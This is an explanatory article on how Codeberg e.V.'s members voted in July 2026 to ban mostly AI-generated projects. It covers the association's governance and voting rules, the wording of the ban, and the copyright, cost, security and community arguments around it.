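# How Codeberg's members voted in July 2026 to ban mostly AI-generated projects

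## What Codeberg is and who runs it

Codeberg e.V., a nonprofit association in Berlin, owns and runs the code-hosting site Codeberg.org. In July 2026 its members voted to ban projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code. The ballot closed on 22 July with 358 votes in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions, according to *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, which Codeberg published the next day. FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on. About half of the association's active members, who pay dues and may vote, took part.

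### Forges and vibe-coded projects

Codeberg.org is a forge, a website that hosts software projects. Projects there keep their code in Git, a program that records every change to a set of files, so developers can see who changed what and return to any earlier version. Git works without a website, and each developer normally has a full copy of the code and its history. A forge adds tools for working on the code together. Users can report and discuss bugs, and an outsider who wants to fix something can open a pull request, a proposed change shown line by line on a page where others can comment before a maintainer accepts or rejects it. Many projects also rely on a forge for CI/CD, which means the host's machines automatically build and test the program, and sometimes release it, each time the code changes.

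The code is therefore the easy part to move. In *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, a response to the Codeberg vote, Maganti (2026) argued that many places can host a Git repository (one project's store of code) but very few can host a community. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned forge that Codeberg's supporters want to get away from, gives projects a shared pool of accounts, habits and ways of being discovered, and in Maganti's view no other forge has matched that at a similar scale. Maganti argued that the vote disappointed many people because they had hoped Codeberg would be the general replacement for GitHub and felt that its members had just excluded them.

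Four months after the vote, an outage unrelated to AI showed how much projects depend on a forge. On 18 November 2026 NameSilo, the company where the association had registered its domain, suspended codeberg.org. Codeberg (2026) reported that morning that the domain had disappeared from its NameSilo account, that nobody had forgotten to renew it and that the login history showed nothing suspicious. All of the site's services became unreachable. OpenNET's *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026) named the operating system Gentoo Linux, the programming language Zig and the software package manager Guix among the projects that use these services for development. heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) reported that the site was down for hours, apparently because of an email from the United States. Developers still had their own copies of the code, but they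 could not get at the bug reports and pull requests on the site.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code. Codeberg acknowledged in its announcement that some programmers delegate a specific task to LLMs now and then, while others rarely write code by hand any more. In a vibe-coded project, an LLM generated most of the code, and a person wrote or checked little of it. The French developer site Developpez.com used nearly the same definition in *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub*, with AI producing most or all of an application and people contributing little directly.

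Mostly AI-generated projects are a problem for a forge's host partly because of their scale. One person using an LLM can produce as much code as a team, and each change can trigger more builds and tests on the host's machines and leave another large file to store. Codeberg complained of projects with a single developer and virtually no users that take up as much capacity as some of its largest community projects, or more. It published no usage figures with the complaint, so outsiders cannot tell how many such projects there are.

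### The site and the association

People use "Codeberg" for both the site and the association, which causes much of the confusion about the vote. Codeberg.org is the forge, and Codeberg e.V. is the legal body behind it. According to Codeberg's documentation, newcomers don't need to join the association to use the site or help develop it.

The "e.V." in Codeberg e.V. stands for *eingetragener Verein* (registered association), a German legal form for a club or nonprofit that its members govern under written bylaws. A registered association is a legal person, so it can own servers, employ staff and sign contracts in its own name. It has no shareholders. Codeberg's *Bylaws* date from September 2018, and members have amended them since. Under them, the association may spend money only on its stated purposes, and members have no claim on its assets when they leave. If the association dissolves,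 its remaining assets go to a public or tax-privileged body that must use them to promote education.

Codeberg e.V.'s purpose is to promote the creation, collection, distribution and preservation of free software and other free content. Its founders wrote in the preamble to the bylaws that millions of volunteers create software of great value and then hand control of it to commercial platforms, which mostly operate under US law and whose continued existence nobody outside can control. They wanted the association to provide a nonprofit alternative that relies as little as possible on outside proprietary services. Codeberg.org therefore runs on Forgejo, a free program for operating a forge, whose development the association has backed since 2022. Anyone can install Forgejo on their own server, and a project that leaves Codeberg.org can move to another Forgejo site with little technical trouble.

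This purpose limited what the site hosts long before anyone proposed a rule on AI. Every user accepts the Terms of Use, which set out what people may put on Codeberg.org. Codeberg expects public projects to carry a licence that lets others reuse and adapt them. It tolerates private material only in small amounts, as a convenience for people who contribute to free software. Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of 100 MB as a rule of thumb. Companies that want private hosting for commercial work are told to install Forgejo themselves. Maganti, who was not surprised by the vote, said Codeberg had always presented itself as an alternative with a mission and never as neutral infrastructure.

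### Assembly, Presidium and Executive Board

The association's highest body is the general assembly, a yearly online meeting of the members that Codeberg also calls the Annual Assembly. Members use it to elect the Presidium and the auditors, decide the budget and settle what the bylaws call fundamental questions. They also approve the association's rules, including the site's Terms of Use, which is why a question about AI-generated code came before them. Between yearly meetings, members can force an extraordinary assembly, which takes 100 members if the association has more than 1,000.

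The Presidium directs the association between assemblies. It has five to eight elected members who serve for two years, and it may add up to two more by a two-thirds vote of its own. It carries out the assembly's decisions, sets goals for the Executive Board and oversees the board's work. In a letter to its members in late 2025, Codeberg said the Presidium meets a few times a month, answers emails and press inquiries, and organises teams of volunteers. The assembly had just filled all eight seats for 2025 to 2027 with people living in three European countries. Until then, every Presidium member had been German.

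The Executive Board handles day-to-day business, bears legal liability and represents the association under the German Civil Code. The Presidium appoints one to three of its own members to the board for one-year terms and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. For 2025 to 2026 it chose Otto Richter, Moritz Marquardt and William Zijl. Ordinary members have no direct say over who sits on the board, but they elect the Presidium and can remove its members by a two-thirds majority.

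### Members and users

Anyone can open a free account on Codeberg.org and become a user, but becoming a member of the association requires a separate application and yearly dues. The bylaws bind only members. *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* (Holwerda, 2026) blurred this distinction by crediting the decision to the "user base" in its headline ("slopcoded" is a hostile word for vibe-coded), though the article itself correctly referred to members.

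The bylaws provide for three kinds of member. The table compares them with ordinary users and lists the minimum dues and the numbers Codeberg reported in late 2025.

| | Who | Minimum dues per year | Vote in the assembly | Number, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active member | People only | €24, or €12 on a low income | Yes | 786 |
| Supporting member | People, companies and other organisations | €24 or €12 for people, €100 for organisations | No | 415, including 61 corporations |
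| Honorary member | People whom the assembly honours for outstanding contributions | None | Yes | 7 |
| User without membership | Anyone with an account | None | No | Most of over 200,000 accounts |

Active and supporting members pay the same minimum, so the right to vote costs nothing extra. On its membership form, Codeberg describes active membership as meant for active contributors to free software, and supporting membership as meant for individuals who are short of time. Supporting members cannot vote, but they can speak at the assembly and submit motions. A company that joins as a supporting member can therefore submit a motion, but no company can vote on one, however much it pays.

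People must apply and be accepted before they can vote. The Executive Board decides on each application unless the Presidium objects. The board does not have to explain a rejection, but the applicant can take the matter to the general assembly. The Presidium can also expel a member by a two-thirds vote for violating the bylaws or the association's interests, after giving the member two weeks to respond.

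The table adds up to 1,208 members, of whom 793 could vote. The site has over 200,000 accounts and over 300,000 repositories, so there is roughly one voter for every 250 accounts. Some people hold several accounts and many accounts are idle, so voters make up a larger share of active users, but they are still a small minority. Nearly any individual could apply to become a voting member for €24.

The association has grown fast. In November 2023 it had 401 members, 281 of them active, and the site had just passed 100,000 projects (Codeberg, 2023). Two years later the membership had tripled. Codeberg reported 1,691 paying members when it first made its budget public, in a post that Laoutaris (2025), in *Codeberg*, dates to 15 May 2026. It did not break that figure down by kind of member, but if the 516 ballots cast in July came from about half of the active members, there were roughly 1,000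 active members by then.

### Money, staff and machines

Dues and donations fund Codeberg e.V. It spent about €300 in 2019, and Codeberg described its budgets since then as much larger, without giving a total in the post. If each of the 1,691 paying members gave €24 a year, dues would bring in about €40,600. The actual amount may differ because some members pay reduced rates, while organisations and people who choose to pay more contribute above €24.

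Codeberg also receives donations, many of them small. According to Liberapay, a service for recurring gifts, Codeberg had 362 donors there who gave under a public name, and the first on its list of top patrons gave €11.53 a week, or about €600 a year. The association has no investor or large sponsor, which it presents as a strength because nobody can use money to push it in a direction its members do not want. But it also has no backer to cover a sudden rise in expenses, only the reserves that members set aside when they vote on the budget each year.

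Two people work for the association part-time. Andreas Shimokawa, who also sits on the Presidium, looks after the systems and writes software. Anja Hänel joined in September 2025 to handle membership and accounts. Volunteers do most of the rest. In late 2025 the whole site ran on three servers in a rented facility in Berlin, where another volunteer association provides the network connection and rack space. One server was a second-hand gift, which had replaced a machine running on one processor because the slot for the other had broken.

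Commercial forges can charge a customer who uses a lot of storage or computing time, but Codeberg doesn't accept payment for extra resources because it wants every free-software project to have the same chances. A project that needs more than 750 MiB for its code, or more than 1.5 GiB for packages and attachments, must ask first, and the administrators decide whether the request is reasonable. When a project uses far more than its share, the association can either pay for it out of other people's dues and donations or refuse to host it.

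That choice has become more expensive. When Codeberg announced the result of the vote, it reported that a type of drive it had bought for €700 some years ago cost €3,700 by July 2026 and was often out of stock. It blamed the demand for hardware to train and run LLMs. One drive now costs as much as the minimum dues of 154 members, up from 29.

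## The rules a vote on the Terms of Use must follow

Codeberg had to change its Terms of Use to turn such projects away, and only its members could approve the change. Under § 8(1)(g) of Codeberg's bylaws, the general assembly approves the "platform terms of use", along with the privacy policy, the fee regulations and the election regulations. The rest of § 8 covers how the assembly meets, and § 9 covers how it votes.

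Only the German text of the bylaws is binding. Codeberg also publishes an unofficial English translation, which it still revises. In December 2025 Panagiotis Vasilopoulos, who sits on the Presidium, changed "business plan" to "financial plan" to avoid suggesting that the association meant to operate like an ordinary business. The translation uses "requests" for what an English-speaking club would call motions.

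The German Civil Code applies where the bylaws leave something open. Germany's federal election authority, the Bundeswahlleiterin, publishes an extract from the code as *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*. In it, § 40 lists the default rules that an association may replace with its own, including the majorities for ordinary decisions and for new bylaws. The list does not include a minority's right to force an assembly, so an association cannot abolish that right.

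### What the Presidium may decide alone

Codeberg's founders could have treated the Terms of Use as day-to-day business and left them to the Executive Board, which would have made changes much quicker. The Presidium can decide by online vote in as little as three days. It needs a simple majority with at least half its members taking part, so with eight members, three votes can be enough.

The Presidium can use this faster procedure to appoint the Executive Board, change the current year's financial plan, set up teams of volunteers and carry out the assembly's decisions. Dismissing the board or expelling a member requires a two-thirds majority. The Presidium can therefore work out how to apply a ban that the members have approved, but it cannot add a ban to the terms by itself. The Executive Board can amend the bylaws only if a court, the tax office or the law requires a change, or if the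 change is editorial, and it must tell the members by the next assembly. The bylaws contain no such exception for the Terms of Use.

Requiring members' approval could delay Codeberg's response if a new kind of abuse appeared just after a yearly assembly. But the administrators can deal with a single project that overloads the machines without a new rule, since they already decide who gets extra storage. The bylaws are less clear about emergencies, because they require the assembly's "approval" of the terms but don't specify whether it must come before a change takes effect. The question didn't arise in 2025 and 2026 because Codeberg asked the members first.

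### Notice and deadlines

The Presidium must call the assembly once a year, in the first half if possible. It must send the invitation at least six weeks ahead, with the agenda and any motions it has already received. Members can send further motions to the Executive Board until two weeks before the meeting. For an assembly on 1 July, the invitation would be due by 20 May and members' motions by 17 June.

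A motion to change the Terms of Use can therefore arrive four weeks after the invitation, or later if the assembly agrees to treat it as urgent. The Civil Code's default is stricter, making a decision valid only if the invitation named its subject. Codeberg keeps that protection for changes to the bylaws, where the invitation must include both the current and the proposed text. For everything else, members can submit motions in response to the agenda, but others may have two weeks or less to consider a late one.

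Codeberg's members can discuss a motion once it is public, but the bylaws do not set aside any time for discussion. By contrast, under the *Online Voting* rules of KDE e.V., the association behind the KDE desktop software, a week of discussion comes before a week of voting, and any member can ask for a second week of discussion.

The bylaws also do not require Codeberg to notify users who are not members, although the terms apply to them too. Codeberg can still choose to tell them. It emailed all its users about its new privacy policy when the policy took effect in October 2025.

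### The online assembly and remote voting

Under § 8(3), the regular assembly takes place on an online platform that only members can enter, using personal login details. If technical problems stop the meeting, the association has a month to hold it on another date. If the problems last longer, or if a decision cannot wait, members meet in the traditional way. The Civil Code lets members approve purely virtual assemblies. HSB's *Hybride und virtuelle Versammlungen*, a legal guide for German clubs, counts telephone conferences, chat, email and voting tools as suitable ways to take part.

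Codeberg has members in several countries, and some will be at work or asleep during an online meeting. The bylaws therefore require that members be able to vote remotely in elections, on changes to the bylaws and on motions that affect members' rights or obligations. Voting members must receive the documents at least two weeks before voting closes. A 14-day ballot, like Codeberg's in July 2026, just meets this rule if the documents go out when voting opens.

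It is debatable whether a change to the Terms of Use needs a remote vote. The terms apply to people as users of the site, so they don't affect a member without an account. But most members presumably have accounts, and a ban on some of their projects affects what they may do there. Codeberg held a remote vote in July, which was safer because a member who missed the meeting could otherwise have complained about being shut out.

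The bylaws leave further details to separate election regulations, which may also allow elections and decisions by remote vote without a meeting. The assembly approves these regulations by simple majority, so members can change how a ballot is run more easily than they can change the bylaws. They cannot use the regulations to lower the two-thirds majority for new bylaws or to give supporting members a vote, because the bylaws set those rules.

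### No minimum turnout

§ 9(2) allows every properly called assembly to make decisions, however few people take part. This is common in Germany. *Abstimmungen*, a guide from the regional sports federation LSB Sachsen-Anhalt, says that the law sets no minimum turnout. It advises clubs to state in their bylaws that no minimum applies, because attendance at assemblies has fallen sharply.

A court case in Gesetze Bayern (2020), the Bavarian state's legal database, shows how hard a quorum can be to meet. An association with 1,420 voting members required 51% of them, or 725 people, to be present for a change to its bylaws. No more than 79 had come to any of its previous four yearly assemblies. A special meeting in October 2018 drew 260, who backed the new bylaws by 259 to 1 but were still far short of the quorum.

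A turnout threshold also gives opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose a vote is valid only if at least 500 of 1,000 eligible people take part, and 400 support a motion while 150 oppose it. If all 550 vote, the motion passes. If the opponents don't vote, only 400 ballots come in and the motion fails.

The drawback is that a handful of people could in principle change the rules for more than 200,000 accounts. Some German clubs guard against this when they vote without a meeting. Landessportbund Hessen (2023), another sports federation, offers a model clause under which such a vote counts only if at least half of the voting members take part. Codeberg's July ballot differed because it followed a meeting, but with turnout around 50%, it might have met or missed that threshold by a few ballots. Codeberg instead relies on notice and remote voting to give every voting member a chance to take part,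 and the result stands even if most of them don't.

### A simple majority for the terms, two thirds for the bylaws

The assembly normally decides by simple majority. The chair can't break a tie, so a tied proposal is rejected and the existing rule stays in force.

How abstentions are counted can decide a close vote. LSB Sachsen-Anhalt gives the example of ten members, of whom five vote yes, four vote no and one abstains. The motion passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, because an abstention does not count as a vote, but fails if it needs a majority of the members present, which is six. The Civil Code uses votes cast. Codeberg's bylaws expressly exclude abstentions from the count in the Presidium's votes but do not mention them for the assembly's votes, so the code's default should apply to a vote on the Terms of Use.

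Under the English translation, changes to the bylaws need two thirds of the "recorded votes", which may or may not include abstentions. If 64 members vote yes, 32 vote no and 4 abstain, the yes side has exactly two thirds of the 96 votes for or against, but only 64% of the 100 ballots. Resolving this would require checking the German text.

| | Change to the Terms of Use | Change to the bylaws |
|---|---|---|
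| Notice | Members can submit a motion up to two weeks before the assembly, or later if the assembly accepts it as urgent | The invitation must include the current and proposed text six weeks ahead |
| Remote voting | Compulsory if the change affects members' rights or obligations | Always compulsory |
| Minimum turnout | None | None |
| Majority | Simple majority | Two thirds |
| Entry in the public register | Not needed | Needed before the change takes effect |

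Codeberg's two-thirds requirement for new bylaws is lower than the code's default of three quarters, but much higher than the requirement for the Terms of Use. There is a good case for making the bylaws harder to change. They set out the association's purpose and who holds power in it, so a narrow majority should not be able to rewrite them. The Terms of Use deal with practical matters such as licences, private files and harmful code, and they need revising as the site changes. If changing them also required two thirds, just over a third of voters could keep an outdated rule in force.

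But the terms also decide whose projects can stay. After the July vote, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher argued that a host needs to be predictable and reasonably neutral more than it needs to be democratic. In his view, a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and less neutral than a corporation, because a majority can decide that certain projects and people no longer belong.

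Codeberg's bylaws are a kind of constitution, and a simple majority cannot change them. They mostly protect members, with rights including speaking, submitting motions, voting if they are active members, and responding before they are expelled. The bylaws give no project a right to remain on the site, so Ronacher's objection is fair for people who only host code there. Members could meet it by adding a few basic guarantees for users to the bylaws, where removing them would take a two-thirds majority. They could also require a larger majority for any new ban, but that would make bans harder to pass when the site needs one quickly.

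### Who gets a vote

Each active or honorary member has one vote and cannot transfer it. The Civil Code also rules out transferring a vote unless an association's bylaws allow it. No one can gain extra votes by collecting proxies from members who have lost interest. A busy member cannot ask a friend to vote for them either, but remote voting makes that less of a problem.

Supporting members can't vote, which keeps companies from gaining influence through their dues and leaves decisions to people who say they want to take part in the association's work. This is a weak test, because the bylaws define an active member as a person who "wants to actively participate" and don't require proof of having written code or volunteered. The bylaws also set no waiting period before a new member can vote. A campaign could in theory recruit supporters shortly before an assembly, and the main check would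 be the Executive Board's power to reject applications.

Users outside the association cannot vote, even though they must follow the terms and some may lose their place on the site. If every account had a vote, one person could vote several times by opening free accounts. Members have to apply and pay €24 in dues, so Codeberg at least knows roughly who is voting. Their dues also help pay for the machines whose use they are regulating.

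A member who hosts a mostly AI-generated project could presumably still vote on the ban. The Civil Code bars members from voting on a contract or lawsuit between themselves and the association, but the ban is a general rule for all users.

### Forcing an extraordinary assembly

The bylaws allow another vote before 2027. The Presidium must call an extraordinary assembly immediately if the association's interest requires it, or if enough members demand one in writing (email counts) and state their purpose and reasons. After the July ballot, one commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, thought the result would stand until someone could propose another vote the following year.

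It now takes 100 members to force an assembly, about 6% of the 1,691 paying members that Codeberg reported in May 2026. The threshold stays at 100 as the association grows, but would be a tenth of the members if there were 1,000 or fewer. All members count towards the threshold, so supporting members can help force an assembly even though they cannot vote in it. Codeberg's auditors can also demand an assembly if they find something in the accounts that justifies it.

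If the Presidium refuses a valid demand from the members, the local court can authorise them to call the assembly themselves. How soon they would meet is less certain. Lumer's *Außerordentliche Mitgliederversammlung* notes that bylaws may set shorter notice periods for extraordinary assemblies than for ordinary ones. Codeberg's bylaws require the Presidium to act immediately but set no separate notice period for extraordinary assemblies, and their six-week rule appears in the paragraph on the yearly meeting.

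The low threshold protects a minority from having to wait up to a year for a hearing. But it could tire out volunteers if the losing side demanded a new vote after every defeat. Even after getting a hearing, opponents of a rule need more votes than its supporters to remove it.

### The votes of 2019 and 2025

In 2019 the association's 38 active members were polled on a change to the bylaws. Codeberg reported 28 votes in favour, none against and 4 abstentions. The share in favour was well above two thirds whether or not abstentions are counted, and the yes votes came from 74% of all active members. The proposed text was a pull request, which Codeberg merged into the bylaws after the poll. Codeberg then needed a notary to register the change and the tax office to confirm it before it could issue tax receipts for dues and donations.

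The site had 1,046 users at the time, or about one active (voting) member for every 28 accounts. By late 2025, it had one for roughly every 250. The rules for changing the terms had become more important because they now affected many more people outside the association.

The 2025 vote on licences is a closer precedent, because it changed the Terms of Use. Until then, projects had to use a licence approved as free or open source by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative. That suited programs, but technically ruled out blogs and books under Creative Commons licences, which let others share and adapt a work, along with some artwork for free games and slides from conference talks. Codeberg had quietly tolerated such projects but found that the wording put some people off.

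The general assembly approved a new text, again drafted as a pull request, after what Codeberg described as long discussions with members and the wider community. The terms now accept licences for free cultural works as well as for software and hardware, but still exclude Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Codeberg also wanted to depend less on outside organisations to define what counts as free. It announced the approval in its newsletter without giving a vote count.

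The bylaws require the same simple majority to allow projects that the terms had excluded, as the 2025 change did, and to ban some that had been allowed, as the 2026 change did.

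## The two AI motions and the reasons given for them

Codeberg's members voted on two AI motions after their 2026 assembly. One was a promise that Codeberg would not train AI on what people host there. The other, pull request 1253, added the ban on mostly AI-generated projects to the Terms of Use. Both passed, but Codeberg described the ban as more controversial.

### The promise not to train AI

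Codeberg promised that neither the forge nor its associated services would use projects' code or users' data to train LLMs and similar tools, which it defined as tools "whose purpose is to create output modelled after their training input". A spam filter that learns from reported spam would probably fall outside that definition, because it sorts messages rather than writing them.

The promise changed little in practice. Codeberg had already written in its privacy policy that it does not want to need people's data, and It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* described the motion as making an implied promise formal. The promise binds only Codeberg, so an AI company can still download public projects and train on them.

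In the motion's last sentence, which is much broader, the association calls these technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". Members who only wanted Codeberg to promise to leave their data alone had to accept that judgement too. The ban is milder, since it allows developers to use AI for part of their work.

### What the ban covers

The new clause is point 2.7 of the Terms of Use, according to It's FOSS. It bars users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. It names Claude and OpenAI Codex only as examples, so the ban also covers other companies' tools. The stated reasons are that such projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code.

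The ban isn't limited to projects that raise these concerns. A project written mostly by an AI tool would break the rule even if its developer could show that its copyright was sound and that an expert had checked it for harmful code.

The rule applies to whole projects. A maintainer may use an AI assistant to find a bug or write a function, or accept AI-generated pull requests, as long as generated code doesn't make up most of the project. Holwerda called the result a "complete ban" on slopcoded projects and took it as a sign that programmers oppose AI. A reader correctly replied under the article that the amendment still allows AI coding assistants.

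In another respect, the clause is wider than its supporters' talk of "vibe-coded projects" suggests, because it depends only on who wrote the code, not on whether anyone checked it. If an experienced developer had an LLM write most of a program and then reviewed every line, the project would still break the rule as worded.

"Mostly" presumably means more than half, but the clause does not specify half of what. Suppose a developer writes a 6,000-line program by hand and an LLM then adds 7,000 lines of tests. By line count, 54% of the project is AI-generated, although a person wrote everything that its users run. Deleting the tests would make the project comply with the rules, but it would also make the project worse. The clause also leaves unclear how to count a generated function that a person later rewrote, or an old handwritten program that an LLM translated into another programming language.

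Git can't settle such cases because it records who submitted a change and when, but not how that person produced it. Some AI tools add a line crediting themselves, but a developer can remove it. An exact percentage would therefore have been hard to enforce, and a vague word at least lets moderators use common sense. But developers can't be sure in advance whether their project may stay. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, objected to this kind of uncertainty, though he accepted that Codeberg may run its site as it likes.

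### How the text reached the ballot

The blogger マリウス writes in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg* that the clause appeared on 29 June as a proposal for the assembly. The 14-day ballot closed on 22 July, so it must have opened around 8 July, about nine days after the proposal appeared. Neither Codeberg's announcement nor the It's FOSS report names who proposed the clause.

The date is late for a member's motion, because these are due two weeks before the assembly, which met before the ballot opened. Unless the assembly accepted this motion as urgent, the Executive Board probably received some form of it before the pull request set out the exact wording.

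Voters could not amend the text. When someone suggested better wording for a companion motion on cryptocurrency projects, the person who had opened the pull request replied that the text had to stay as it was because it had gone out for voting, according to traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, a copy of the discussion. They added that the Presidium or the Executive Board could make small clarifications afterwards. The same presumably applied to the AI clause, so a member who supported the idea but disliked the word "mostly" had to accept or reject the whole text.

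### Copyright and harmful code

Free licences depend on copyright. The author of a program owns the copyright and uses a licence to let others copy and change the program on certain conditions. German law protects only works that a person created, so code that an LLM wrote with little human input may have no copyright owner. The developer who publishes it would then have nothing to license. An LLM may also reproduce someone else's protected code from its training data. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* mentioned the unclear status of both the generated code and the training data.

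Anyone can still use code that nobody owns. The lack of copyright matters most for copyleft licences, which require people who pass on a changed version to share it under the same terms. Nobody can then enforce that condition. Codeberg also complained of "license laundering", in which an LLM generates copyleft code from its training data without the licence conditions.

Copyright is a good reason to care who wrote the code, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be at half. A 100,000-line project that is 40% AI-generated may stay, even though 40,000 of its lines have doubtful status, while a 2,000-line script written entirely by an LLM must go. An anonymous poster in *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law* suggested that "mostly" was there to ensure enough human input for the person sharing the code to own it. That may have been the intention,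 but a large human contribution to one part of a program does not give anyone copyright in another part that an LLM wrote alone, and one file copied from elsewhere can infringe copyright even if the rest is handwritten.

The argument about harmful code is less about authorship. Codeberg already banned harmful code, whoever wrote it. The new concern is that people publish generated code without reading it and so can't know what it does. That is a reason to require review, but the new rule bans even a carefully reviewed AI-generated program while allowing a beginner's unreviewed one.

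Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber who had recently moved to Codeberg and donated thousands of dollars, thought Codeberg had the security argument backwards. This account of his reply is from *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a machine-written summary of his video, so the details may be inexact. He asked viewers which was more likely to be secure, a random package generated with the best current models or one written by a random below-average developer. About 90% chose the generated one. He also said that Claude Code and Codex refuse to build openly malicious software, while only the law stops a person from doing so.

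A poll of Browne's own audience measures what his viewers believe, not how many flaws the code contains. A refusal to write malware doesn't prevent accidental mistakes either. But he has a point about consistency. Codeberg hosts the work of weak programmers without checking it first, so justifying a stricter rule for generated code on security grounds requires evidence that such code is more dangerous, which Codeberg didn't give with the clause.

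マリウス cited Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and accepts LLMs as a tool if people hold the output to the usual standard. It's FOSS answered that Linux is a special case, because its many reviewers tend to catch bad AI-generated patches quickly. Most projects on a forge have no such reviewers.

### Crawlers, drives and little-used projects

Codeberg published its announcement the day after the ballot closed. Bastian Greshake Tzovaras wrote it with two Executive Board members, Otto Richter and William Zijl. Most of their reasons concerned costs and collaboration. They touched on copyright only in the complaint about licence laundering and did not mention harmful code. Because they wrote the post after the vote, it is evidence of what the association's leaders thought but a poor guide to why 358 members voted yes.

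They began with crawlers, programs that AI companies use to collect training data. Anyone can copy a whole project from Codeberg with one Git command, but Codeberg complained that the crawlers instead try to open every page, including every way of filtering a list of bug reports and every file as it stood after each change. A project with 1,000 files and 5,000 recorded changes could have up to 5 million such file pages, even though most files stay the same from one change to the next. These visits cause database queries that use a lot of computing power. Administrators respond with limits and blocks, which also get in the way of ordinary users.

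AI crawlers do strain the site, but the ban does almost nothing to reduce that load. Crawlers read handwritten projects too, and AI companies may find human-written code more useful for training. Codeberg's promise not to train AI has no effect on those companies either. The load justifies blocking crawlers, which Codeberg was already trying to do.

The price of drives is more closely connected to the ban. Codeberg owns its servers, so higher cloud prices don't affect it directly, but it pays more whenever it replaces or adds hardware. With drives at about five times their old price, it has to be more careful about what it stores. It's FOSS supported the ban partly because Codeberg is growing and can't risk cost overruns. But a gigabyte costs the same to store whether the code is handwritten or generated, so higher prices are a reason for tighter limits on everyone, unless generated projects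 use much more than their share.

Codeberg complained that some one-developer "ghost projects" strained its servers through heavy CI/CD testing and the large files they often publish for download. It wrote that a project sometimes seemed to support more platforms than it had users. SourceHut (2026), a forge run by its owner and staff, made a similar observation a month later when it announced its own restrictions, saying that vibe-coded projects as a class were outliers. マリウス, who opposed the ban, also accepted that LLM-driven projects strain a forge's machines.

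So the problem is probably real, though its size is unknown. A rule about resource use would address it more directly, because the ban covers a small generated script that costs almost nothing to host but not a handwritten project that fills a drive. Codeberg can also measure storage and computing time, while it usually has to guess whether AI wrote the code.

マリウス proposed having developers tick a box if their project contains AI-generated code. Codeberg would then move such projects to separate machines with their own quotas, and might charge for usage. Anyone caught hiding AI-generated code would be permanently banned. This would put the costs on the people causing them, but volunteers would have to run a second set of machines and perhaps a billing system. Codeberg also refuses on principle to sell extra resources, and it would still have to find out whether a person or an AI wrote the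 code.

A simpler option would be to limit CI/CD time for all projects and let the administrators make exceptions, as they already do for storage. Large community projects would need to request exceptions, which would give volunteers more requests to read. The best practical argument for the authorship rule is that it spares those projects the paperwork. But moderators still have to judge whether each suspected project is mostly AI-generated, which is harder than judging whether a project with no users needs 20 builds a day.

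### Solo developers and lost trust

Under the heading "The development team of none", Codeberg also told vibe coders that they often work alone, without a community, while using resources as if they had a large team. マリウス found that out of touch, arguing that most free-software developers work alone and that their only "community" is users who request features or report bugs. The blogger had published small handwritten tools for decades, and none had attracted the kind of community Codeberg described.

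マリウス offered no figures for the claim about most developers, but the objection holds without them. If a lack of contributors made a project unworthy of hosting, Codeberg would have to remove many handwritten projects but could keep an AI-generated program with dozens of active maintainers. Codeberg's complaint makes more sense when applied to projects that have few users and use its machines heavily, which again suggests a rule on resources.

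Trust has more to do with who wrote the code. Maintainers who were told to expect help from volunteers now receive pull requests that took a minute to generate and take far longer to review. Visitors find it harder to tell an experienced developer's project from one that nobody has checked. According to Codeberg, people who did careful work are accused of using an LLM, while others tell their LLMs to hide signs that the work was generated.

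The ban helps with only part of this. It doesn't stop people from sending generated pull requests to handwritten projects, which is where maintainers lose the time. It could help visitors by making it more likely that a person wrote what they find on Codeberg. But it also gives developers a new reason to hide their use of AI, which would make the suspicion worse. Browne blamed hostility like Codeberg's for the hiding, according to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*. A rule requiring developers to disclose generated code would give visitors more information, as long as honest developers could follow it without losing their place.

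These complaints reflect a broader argument about what Codeberg is for. Codeberg fears a cycle in which people use LLMs to generate programs for their own needs instead of improving ones that others share. As fewer people contributed, working together would become less rewarding, and still more people would generate their own. The site would then fill with software that nobody else uses or maintains. Browne offered two of his own AI-assisted open-source programs as counterexamples. They show that people can share such software, but two programs by a well-known YouTuber are weak evidence of what most people do.

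Someone who wants Codeberg to support human collaboration has a good reason to ask who wrote the code, even if the project is small and secure, but someone who wants it to host as much useful free software as possible has no such reason. The bylaws are compatible with both views, since they commit the association to free software without requiring that people write it by hand or in groups.

Codeberg also objected to the AI industry as a whole, including the energy and water data centres use. It wrote that data centres already take 40% of the electricity in Frankfurt, and that operators want to burn fossil fuels to meet growing demand. Moving a finished project to another host saves none of the energy an LLM used to write it. For members who share these objections, the ban is mainly a way to take a position, and Codeberg called the change a "strong signal" about the projects it wants to support.

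### Where members debated the draft

People could comment on the motion's pull request, and Codeberg says members also discuss proposals live at the assembly before voting. Browne objected that much of the debate had taken place in a members-only forum, so outsiders could see the proposed text but not the discussion behind it.

One comment in traeai's copy of the cryptocurrency discussion supports part of his account. The commenter tried to open a linked thread on Codeberg's forum about "taking a stance against cryptocurrency" and got a message that the page could not be found. An outsider might get that message for a members-only thread, though a deleted page would produce it too.

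*Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating* reports that Codeberg told Browne that volunteers run the association and have no capacity to publish ongoing discussions. Anyone who wants a say can join, but the quoted price of $12 a year is misleading because the minimum is €24 and only people on low incomes pay €12. A member of the Presidium also compared the forum to a novelist's draft or a lawmaker's unfinished bill, which the public can't read either. Browne replied that Linux kernel developers hold such discussions on public mailing lists. He planned to apply for membership and argue his case from inside.

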